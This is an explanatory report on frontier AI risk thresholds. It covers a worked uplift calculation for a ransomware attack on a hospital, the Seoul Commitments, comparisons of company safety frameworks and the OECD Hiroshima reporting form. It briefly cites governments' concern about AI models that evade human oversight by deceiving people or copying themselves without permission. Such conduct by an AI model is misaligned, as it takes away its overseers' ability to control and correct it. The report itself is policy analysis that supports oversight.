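Yearly loss = attempts × success rate × damage per success

Without the model: 200 × 2% × $10 million = $40 million

With the model: 200 × 3% × $10 million = $60 million

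The model adds $20 million a year in losses. If somebody will tolerate no more than $10 million of added loss, the limit on the success rate can be calculated from that figure.

Highest tolerable rate = old rate + tolerable added loss ÷ (attempts × damage per success)

2% + $10 million ÷ (200 × $10 million) = 2.5%

The model is over the limit. But the developer can't observe real criminals' success rate before release, so it has to turn the 2.5 per cent into something it can test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by dividing an attack into steps and estimating each step's chance of success without AI. Experts then judge how a given score on a measurable indicator, such as a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), would change each estimate.

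Suppose the hospital attack has three steps. The criminals find a usable flaw in 20 per cent of attempts, break in through it in 25 per cent of those cases, and then lock the records in 40 per cent of the break-ins. Multiplying these rates gives the original 2 per cent. If the model helps only with breaking in, it would have to raise the success rate of that step from 25 to 31.25 per cent for the overall rate to reach 2.5 per cent.

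The capability threshold could then be that, with the model's help, people as skilled as these criminals break into a simulated hospital network in more than 31 per cent of attempts. Alternatively, experts might judge that a model which solves 40 per cent of a hacking benchmark would give that much help. The developer would then make 40 per cent its threshold, and might set an alert at 30 per cent to meet its promise to monitor how close a model is to the threshold.

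By the standard formula, a trial with human participants would need roughly 800 independent attempts with the model and 800 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 31.25 per cent. A trial with 50 in each group would usually miss that rise. Raman and colleagues advise that if the range of uncertainty around a result overlaps the threshold, the developer should run a larger test before concluding that the model is safe.

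The threshold also depends on the assumption that the model helps with only one step. A model that made each of the three steps 8 per cent more likely to succeed (raising a 20 per cent chance to 21.6 per cent, for instance) would push the overall success rate just past 2.5 per cent. But the chance of breaking in would rise only to 27 per cent, so the developer's test would show nothing wrong. The test would also miss a model that made attacks cheaper and so more frequent. If criminals made 300 attempts instead of 200 at the same success rate, they would succeed six times a year and the added loss would again be $20 million.

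### The inputs that nobody can measure well

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed calculations of this sort. They had trouble with almost every input. Estimates of damage, for instance, vary widely between sources. In the example, if a successful attack actually costs $20 million, the highest tolerable success rate falls from 2.5 to 2.25 per cent, which halves the room for added help.

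The starting rate of 2 per cent is also becoming harder to estimate. Incident records often don't show whether an attacker used AI, and as criminals come to use it routinely, there will be fewer attacks without AI for comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect that developers may have to recruit participants and measure uplift directly, for which benchmark scores alone are a poor substitute.

Hardly anyone has tried to quantify the risk from biological weapons. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper bound on the risk, but this is little help in predicting what would happen if many more people acquired the necessary skill. An average can also mislead. One extra $10 million attack a year and a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 billion attack both add $10 million to expected annual losses, but few governments would regard them as equivalent. For this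 reason, regulators in other industries often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

Even with perfect data, a company would have to choose what to compare its model with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The choice can determine whether a risk counts as tolerable. Suppose that four successive models each raise the criminals' success rate by half a percentage point, and that the developer compares each with the one before. Each release adds exactly the tolerable $10 million to the yearly loss, but after the fourth, the success rate is 4 per cent and the loss has doubled to $80 million. Koessler and colleagues add that when companies compare their models with competitors' models, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

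Jackson and colleagues still see value in the exercise, because building the model shows which assumptions matter and which step of an attack is the bottleneck, even if nobody trusts the final figure. That seems right. The hospital calculation is too fragile to settle whether a company should release an AI model, but a developer that had done it would know to test all three steps and track the number of attacks.

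### Who should draw the line?

The tolerable loss of $10 million is a different kind of input because data can't determine it. It is a judgment about how much harm to other people is worth accepting for the benefits. The Seoul Commitments leave that judgment to the companies, with advice from others.

There are practical reasons to let companies set their own thresholds. They know their models best and can revise a threshold in weeks. A regulator that set the limits would have to check the companies' estimates and perhaps make its own, which takes expertise that few governments have. Governments that do set limits also disagree about where they should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules in other industries, in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

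Still, a company gains from a release while other people bear most of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide what risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues add that tolerance for harm differs between countries, since infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb may be catastrophic in a poor one. Raman and colleagues also cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

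Losses can also add up across companies. If each of the first 16 signatories allowed itself $10 million of added loss, the total could reach $160 million without any company exceeding its own limit. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, but later replaced them with one limit for all three combined. Only a body with authority over all the companies can set a combined limit for AI.

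The knowledge needed for the calculation is also split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weak points in hospitals or power grids. It would be sensible for governments to set the tolerable total and share what they know about attackers, and for companies to supply the test results. Under Commitment II, companies should seek their home governments' input "as appropriate", which allows this division but doesn't require it of either side.

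### The Seoul Ministerial Statement and the summits that followed

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They aimed to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

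The ministers, unlike the companies, named two threats: a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not name nuclear weapons or cyberattacks among the severe risks. Their first example is a better start on a threat model than anything in the Commitments, because it identifies a kind of attacker and comes close to the idea of uplift. But they gave no measure for "meaningfully", and Jackson and colleagues single out the similar phrase "meaningful uplift" as too loose to enforce consistently.

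The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the statement as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. It quotes Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, as saying that companies would establish the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the point at which risks become severe. Companies would therefore still decide what is intolerable, even if governments finished their part. The United Arab Emirates, home to two companies that accepted the Commitments, signed the statement. China, home to one such company, Zhipu.ai, took part in the day's discussions but did not sign.

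As the Paris summit of February 2025 approached, people working on the subject considered the proposals still outstanding. Raman and colleagues describe a January 2025 report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, and its partners, which urged attendees to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary promises. Raman and colleagues' own paper, dated February 2025, found no common definition, scale or policy for deciding which risks are intolerable. The summit's declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom, a co-host of the Seoul summit, signed it.

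In research published since the New Delhi summit of February 2026, companies still set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. In April, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly expressed acceptable risk through capability thresholds and had no common baseline. In September, Jackson and colleagues traced the company frameworks, academic proposals and international campaign for "red lines" that followed the Ministerial Statement. They found the resulting thresholds largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and their account includes no set of thresholds agreed by the 27 governments. The firmest figures they report come from California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which concerns risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures define how large a catastrophe has to be, but not how likely it may become before a developer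 must stop.

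## What threats and thresholds have the Seoul signatories written down?

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, including its thresholds, before the Paris summit of February 2025. Twelve of the twenty have published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

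Six signatories have not written down threats and thresholds: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two have made partial progress. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

Twelve companies had published a framework as of December 2025, a total that was still unchanged, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, joined after the Seoul summit, so ten of the original sixteen signatories have published one. The six that haven't include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI). Several of the six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, release models that anyone can download, so outsiders can test those models but can't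 read what the companies think criminals might do with them.

The published frameworks change often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a ninth, version 3.4. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic now publishes separate Risk Reports that are meant to quantify the risk from all its deployed models. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It is right to base the threshold on the threat model, since a threshold is only useful if it represents a well-understood danger.

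OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The new document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained the rewrite by saying that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023.

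### What the twelve frameworks have in common

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven describe how they will protect model weights from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, all except Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Only seven say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it, although a threshold is of little use if the test underestimates what the model can do.

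METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, although every signatory had promised both in Seoul. Cohere's framework has neither. These totals include any framework that addresses the subject, whether with a vague sentence about pausing or a detailed procedure.

The companies largely agree on which threats to cover, even though the Seoul Commitments gave them no list. In METR's table of covered threats, every company except Cohere includes biological weapons in some form, and every company except Naver includes cyberattacks or malicious software. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia have an entry for manipulation or persuasion, the nearest match to the disinformation risk in the Hiroshima Code.

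Cohere, which sells AI systems to businesses, chose a different set of risks. Its list covers malware, illegal discrimination, insecure computer code and child sexual exploitation, the last of which the Hiroshima Code doesn't name. The list barely covers catastrophic risks, but it may fairly describe how people would misuse Cohere's products.

### One biological threshold in five frameworks

The five companies compared here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates. Biology is a better comparison than cyberattacks because all five have a threshold for it. The thresholds are worded as METR quoted them in December 2025. Anthropic's comes from version 2.2 of its policy, which the 2026 rewrite replaced. OpenAI was still using its framework to assess a new model in September 2026.

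OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deploy them. A higher level, CBRN-4, covered help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Google DeepMind has one level for these weapons. A model reaches it if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in certain "reference scenarios", to add to expected harm "at severe scale".

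Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical risk. A model is high risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person developing and delivering a known weapon, or to an expert working on a new one. G42 checks whether a model would enable someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, or would help to design new biological weapons that are much more damaging.

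The table applies the yardstick's five questions to these thresholds. For OpenAI and Microsoft it uses the High level, and for Anthropic it uses CBRN-3. It also draws on other parts of the frameworks for the size of the harm and what the company does next.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic (v2.2) | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources; nothing on skill | A person with a science education, or a PhD-level expert | One person with introductory biology |
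| What help does the model give, beyond what is available elsewhere? | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 | "Significant" help; no point of comparison | Uplift over a baseline without generative AI | "Meaningful uplift"; repeating public information counts as low risk | Detailed advice or automation; no point of comparison |
| What steps lead to the harm? | Creating the threat | Creating or obtaining the weapon, then deploying it | Left to "reference scenarios" | Developing and delivering the weapon | Developing the weapon |
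| How large is the harm, and how likely? | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars; no likelihood | "Catastrophic"; no figures | "Expected harm at severe scale"; no figures | No figures | No figures |
| Which test result would change a decision? | No result given; release waits for sufficient safeguards | No result given; release requires stronger safeguards | No result given; the level calls for safeguards | No result given; the level informs safeguards and release | No result given; the level calls for "strict, proactive measures" |

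All five companies describe the attacker, mostly by education or resources, while the G7 Code refers only to "non-state actors". None of their thresholds depends on what the attacker wants, though a group that wants to poison one person needs much less help than a group that wants to start an epidemic.

Small differences in wording could lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model helps a biology graduate grow a known pathogen in a garage but gives no useful advice on releasing it. OpenAI's High threshold covers this model, because the graduate has created the threat. Anthropic's and Microsoft's thresholds arguably do not, because they also require help with deployment or delivery. G42's decision would depend on whether a beginner could have done the same, and Google DeepMind's would depend on what its reference scenarios contain.

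Amazon's threshold is higher still. A non-expert would have to be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon with the model's help. A terrorist group that succeeded once in ten attempts would have a weapon, but its success wouldn't be reliable enough to meet the threshold.

### What the companies compare their models with

OpenAI compares the help its models give with what the tools of 2021 could provide. Because that baseline is fixed, small increases over several releases can't add up unnoticed. Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI works in much the same way.

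Other companies use baselines that change over time. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools, which will increasingly include other companies' AI. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would meet the threshold.

A company that sets its threshold against a fixed baseline can still take competitors into account later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by its added risk relative to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's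 own model would add little risk. That is true of each company separately, but standards could fall across the industry if every company reasons this way.

### Steps, numbers and likelihood

Meta and xAI have published more about how an attack would unfold. Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent and writes scenarios for each. In one of its biological scenarios, small cells of people with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. In another, a well-resourced group of experts obtains a dangerous agent and scales up production. The scenarios identify the attackers and some of the stages, but Meta does not publish how much help each stage would need.

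xAI goes a step further for biological and chemical weapons. It sets out five concrete steps towards a weapon and looks for the critical ones, where blocking the model's help would do most to stop an attacker. Stelling and colleagues consider this the only real risk model published in any of the twelve frameworks.

xAI also has the clearest number. With SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, it wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. An outsider with the same questions could check that. However, the number measures refusals. A model that refuses 96 per cent of restricted questions meets the limit even if the other 4 per cent include the one answer that an attacker needs.

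The companies with thresholds about uplift have chosen the right quantity, but the terms "meaningful" and "significant" don't specify how much uplift is too much. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical response, found clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complained that the safeguards sections mostly omit how certain OpenAI must be that its protections work. It argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without that.

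The signatories' thresholds include almost no estimates of likelihood. xAI's figures for misuse are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's figures for severe harm are at least ten times higher for deaths and a hundred times higher for financial damage. Neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" implies a calculation of probability and severity, but its threshold includes no figure for either.

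Cohere and Nvidia, which have no capability thresholds, come closest to estimating likelihood. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. Nvidia multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. Stelling and colleagues found that neither company ties these ratings to an attack scenario. A rating of "medium" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which attacker and which attack it describes.

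### The cyber thresholds

For cyberattacks, companies more often describe the target than the attacker. Meta's scenario is a fully automated attack on a corporate network that has every software update and requires more than a password for access. A model that could break into only badly defended networks would not meet that description, but it could still close emergency departments, because many hospitals run old software. G42's wording covers attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", so it would include an attack on a hospital if the damage were critical.

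OpenAI's High level similarly covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, but a model can also reach it by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level as one that, given suitable tools, could find and attack unknown flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems without human direction.

Microsoft's High level fits an extortion gang better, because it covers people with low to medium skill and highly disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure. Magic, which makes AI for writing software, describes the most specific attacker in its policy, a malicious person with three months, $1 million worth of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. A model that gave this person a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure would need strong safeguards.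 A tester would know what to simulate from this description, though the amounts are open to dispute.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it would investigate the capability, partly because defenders might use it too. xAI relied mainly on training its models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, since outside tests had found them less capable than a human professional. It had identified critical steps for biological and chemical weapons and was still looking for similar steps in a cyberattack.

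### How Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, used a broader yardstick than the one above, which covers only what a threshold contains. They scored all twelve published frameworks on how well each describes a complete system for managing risk. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (meaning safeguards), and governance. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapted practices in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to AI.

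For each criterion, a company received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 means the framework doesn't address the criterion, 10 means it only acknowledges it, 25 means it treats it partially with few details, 50 means it treats it in moderate detail, and 100 means its treatment is exemplary. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. Each score has a published explanation.

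Overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI scored 33 per cent. The median score for risk identification, the category closest to threat modelling, is 16 per cent.

| Company | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
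| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

A score of 16 per cent is a weighted average of how fully a company's document addresses a set of desirable practices, not the share of risks the company finds. A company could miss the most important danger and still score well for describing how it searches for risks.

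Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. The ceiling is 47 per cent for risk identification and 51 per cent across all four groups. A company could reach roughly three times the typical score by copying what its competitors have already published. But 47 per cent is just below the level that the scale describes as a moderate treatment, so even the industry's combined best work on risk identification is incomplete by this standard.

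The paper's ceiling of 28 per cent for risk analysis looks like a mistake. It equals OpenAI's score in that group, but the combined figure should be higher because G42 and Meta beat OpenAI on individual criteria. The paper gives 30 per cent elsewhere. The difference is small and doesn't affect the figures for risk identification, where the median matches the twelve companies' scores.

### Known threats and unknown ones

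Risk identification consists of classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones, and modelling how a risk leads to harm. Companies do best at classifying known risks. OpenAI scored 63 per cent for its coverage of them and Google DeepMind scored 43 per cent. Companies are weaker at explaining why they left risks out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for this.

Cohere says it left out nuclear and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves because the research on them is immature and often lacks "clear theoretical threat models". That is a reasonable ground for caution about the evidence, but a weak one for leaving out a threat, since a company could help write the missing threat models.

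Meta scored highest on modelling with 41 per cent, followed by xAI with 31. The others ranged from 4 to 29. No company scored above 10 per cent for promising to use red-teaming results to improve its threat model, meaning its account of how an attack might work. If testers posing as an extortion gang found an unexpected way into a simulated hospital network, the company might fix that weakness without checking what else its threat model had missed.

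The companies' commitments are weakest on the search for unknown risks. Eight of the twelve scored zero for committing to look for risks outside their existing categories, and the other four scored 10 per cent. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and Nvidia says that it may test for emerging ones, but none of the three describes a process for finding them. OpenAI had one in an earlier, trial version of its framework, which included a team dedicated to adding new categories of risk. OpenAI also acknowledged in that version that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

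Meta is a partial exception. It describes periodic workshops with experts that could add entirely new threats to its framework, though it doesn't say how often they take place. The study counts these workshops under monitoring after release, where Meta scored 50 per cent for the process and 75 per cent for feeding its findings back into risk assessment. The near-zero scores on unknown risks therefore slightly understate what Meta has promised.

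Companies' frameworks have not always become more detailed with experience. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework referred to particular scientific protocols and to a self-replicating weapon. Version 3.0 replaced these references with uplift in reference scenarios. The company also merged two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into a single general one. It may have found the old numbers misleading, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. Companies can explain such changes, as Anthropic did at length for its 2026 rewrite.

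### How far to trust the scores

The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, also led the proposal from which the criteria come. The assessors therefore designed the standard they are applying and helped one company meet it, though neither fact shows that the scores are wrong.

The study and the yardstick also measure different things. Stelling and colleagues give most of the credit to companies that describe how they find and model threats, whereas the yardstick applies to the threat model that results. Microsoft names attackers at several levels of skill in its biological threshold, yet it shares the lowest score for risk identification. Magic describes its attacker with unusual precision but scored only 12 per cent for risk identification. A company's thresholds and scenarios therefore show which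 threats it fears better than its score does.

Some individual scores are debatable and can depend heavily on how a limit is categorized. Stelling and colleagues found no measurable limits on how safeguards must perform, such as a minimum refusal rate, but xAI's cap of one answer in 20 looks very much like such a limit. The researchers may have classed it as a measure of the model's risk rather than of its safeguards.

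Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The AI Safety Index, by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, uses 33 indicators in six areas and also places Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues, who put Meta one point ahead, attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since the other two also count safety research and reports on particular models, among other things. A one-point lead means little when the scoring requires so much judgement. The low marks across the industry are more informative, because a few generous or harsh decisions could not account for them.

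### The companies' case

The companies can reasonably answer that their frameworks were never meant to contain everything they know. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the public threshold summarises a longer analysis. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each tracked category, which an internal advisory group reviews and approves. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model that had passed a threshold only after adding stronger safeguards and reassessing the model.

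Some of that work appears in other documents. METR notes that Anthropic ran trials of how much its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices and measured how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. Stelling and colleagues left out reports on individual models because a report may describe something that a company did once, whereas a framework is a standing promise. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish more. These are sound reasons for a study of promises, but they mean that a company with excellent tests and a brief framework would score badly, while one that ignored its detailed framework would score well.

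Companies also deliberately keep attack routes secret, because a full account of which steps towards a biological weapon are hardest, and how a model makes them easier, would help someone trying to build one. The Seoul Commitments allow companies to withhold such information. Microsoft promises to publish test results "with care taken to minimize information hazards", and Anthropic says it withholds sensitive details of its evaluations. xAI may show unredacted documents to vetted testers or government agencies, which would let outsiders check the reasoning without making it public.

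Still, Meta and xAI have published outlines of attacks without providing instructions, so a company can keep dangerous details secret without omitting every step. Secrecy is an even weaker reason for leaving out likelihood. A company could publish the yearly chance of a thousand deaths it is prepared to accept, and how often it searches for threats missing from its list, without helping an attacker.

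## What does the OECD reporting form ask, and who checks the answers?

A developer can publicly describe the threats it fears in its Hiroshima report as well as in its safety framework. The report consists of the developer's published answers to the OECD's questionnaire about the Hiroshima Code. How much a reader learns from those answers depends partly on the questions.

### From Trento to the launch

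The G7 took up the problem of monitoring the Code in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, less than five months after the Code was issued. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), a summary by Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year, reports that a G7 working group then asked the OECD to find a way of tracking how organisations apply the Code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from businesses, academics and civil society groups, and 20 organisations from ten countries tried it out between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included developers of advanced AI, as well as universities, start-ups and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing.

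After the pilot, the OECD planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, cut duplication, build an online form and create a brand for participants. It launched the finished form on 7 February 2025 and accepted first-round reports until 15 April. According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, thirteen companies had committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twelve of the thirteen appear to have reported by 23 April, and the OECD dates Amazon's report 31 October.

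### The 39 questions of version 1

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the form, has seven sections and 39 questions. The sections cover risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Most questions call for free-text answers, and some combine several questions.

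The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) estimates that the whole form takes three to four hours, or roughly five or six minutes a question. That is enough time to summarise work a company has already done and written up, but not to produce a threat model.

Section 1 of the form covers finding risks. The right-hand column of the table shows what an organisation could omit and still answer the question.

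| Question | What the OECD asks | What a full answer could omit |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | How the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | Any particular threat |
| 1b | How it identifies and evaluates vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse | Who might misuse the system, and how |
| 1c | How it tests whether a system is fit to leave development, for example by red-teaming | What the testers tried to do, and what result would count as a failure |
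| 1d | Whether it uses incident reports to identify risks (yes or no) | What it learned from them |
| 1e | Whether it uses risk metrics, and with what caveats; who can report problems; whether it has incentives for reporting | The level at which a risk is too high |
| 1f | Whether it uses independent experts, and how; whether third parties can report risks | What the experts found |
| 1g | Whether it uses or helps develop technical standards | How a standard applies to its own models |
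| 1h | How it works with others on risks, "in particular systemic risks" | Which systemic risks it has in mind |

Question 1a uses the phrase "unreasonable risks" from Action 1 of the Code but leaves out the seven risks that Action 1 lists. None of the 39 questions mentions CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, self-replication or critical infrastructure. The OECD does ask about some of the Code's other concerns, with questions on harmful bias, privacy and research into disinformation. It may have kept these subjects and left out ones like CBRN weapons because almost any organisation that uses AI will have something to say about them.

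Question 2g, on cybersecurity, has five parts, all about how the developer protects its own systems, including its model weights. A company could answer at length without saying whether its model can break into other organizations' systems, such as a hospital's. The form also has no question about the "dangerous capabilities" mentioned in Action 4.

The word "misuse" occurs three times in the form. The OECD asks how an organisation finds misuse (1b), deals with it (2h) and shares information about it with others (4e). Each time, misuse comes last in the same list, after vulnerabilities, incidents and emerging risks. An organisation can therefore answer for the whole list at once, perhaps by describing its scheme for reporting software bugs, without ever separating deliberate misuse from ordinary faults.

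### A complete answer with no threat model

Suppose the developer of a general-purpose model that writes good code fills in the form truthfully. The developer grades risks as low, medium or high and calls a risk unreasonable if it is still high after safeguards (1a). It looks for risks through red-teaming, automated scans and user complaints (1b). Before each release, testers spend two weeks trying to obtain harmful output, and a committee reviews the results (1c).

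The developer uses incident reports (1d), measures how often the model refuses harmful requests (1e) and hires an outside security firm (1f). It follows an international standard (1g) and belongs to an industry forum (1h). When it detects misuse, it suspends the account (2h) and warns the other forum members (4e).

These practices are respectable, and they answer every question on the form. But a reader can't tell whether anyone at the company considered a criminal group that wants to lock a hospital's records. The answers don't describe the group's skills, the step of the attack where the model would help most, or the number of patients at risk. They partly address only the last of the yardstick's five questions, because a committee looks at the test results, but they don't specify what result would make the committee say no.

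The form allows fuller answers. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, cites the company's Preparedness Framework in reply to question 1a. The OECD's task was to show how organisations apply the Code, and the G7 doesn't ask for attack scenarios there either. But because the OECD doesn't ask for a threat model, the absence of one from a Hiroshima report is weak evidence that the company doesn't have one.

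### What the Secretariat checks

The OECD Secretariat verifies that an organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. The OECD says the Secretariat does not assess the substance of the answers, so these checks would not catch an exaggerated account of red-teaming. The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

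The OECD publishes submissions in full under the organisation's name. It warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication, and it tells organisations to leave out confidential or otherwise sensitive information. That advice is sensible for a public website, but it gives a careful company a good reason not to explain how its model could help an attacker. The OECD may ask for additional non-public material, which could include such an explanation, but it doesn't commit to asking. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, said they should share such details with trusted actors.

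Such light checking can be defended. To verify a claim about biological weapons testing, the OECD would need biologists, access to the model and probably the test results. Fewer companies might also take part if volunteering meant being audited. The drawback is that a listing does not certify that a company's answers are true.

The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand's web page on any of four grounds:

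- The organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed the form in over a year.
- It fails to respond in time to a request for a further submission.
- Its conduct does not match its report, or it gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

The last ground matters most for misuse and is the hardest to apply when nobody checks the substance of the answers. The OECD's published rules describe no complaints procedure or investigator, so a journalist, a researcher or a former employee would probably have to point out a problem.

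The OECD can apply the second ground just by checking dates, but there is no public sign that it has done so. All 25 reports published in 2025 were still on its list of submissions at the end of November 2026. Nine of the organisations behind them had published nothing there for more than a year, including Amazon, SoftBank, the Israeli developer AI21 and Japan's Preferred Networks. The list also serves as an archive, so an old report on it does not prove that the organisation still has the right to use the brand.

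The OECD may have been lenient because it was replacing the form. Anthropic and OpenAI also went more than twelve months between reports. Both filed in April 2025 and used the new version the next time they reported.

### Nineteen, 20, 24 or 25 reports?

Published totals of organisations reporting on the first version of the form differ mainly because writers counted on different dates. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations, which matches the number on the OECD's list by 23 April 2025. TELUS Digital added a twentieth report on 28 May. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's analysis, is based on those 20 reports. The organisations that submitted them are a different group from the 20 in the pilot.

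Four more reports, from Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA, brought the total to 24 by 18 November. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, lists 24 reports in its table of submissions. Infosys filed the twenty-fifth on 29 December.

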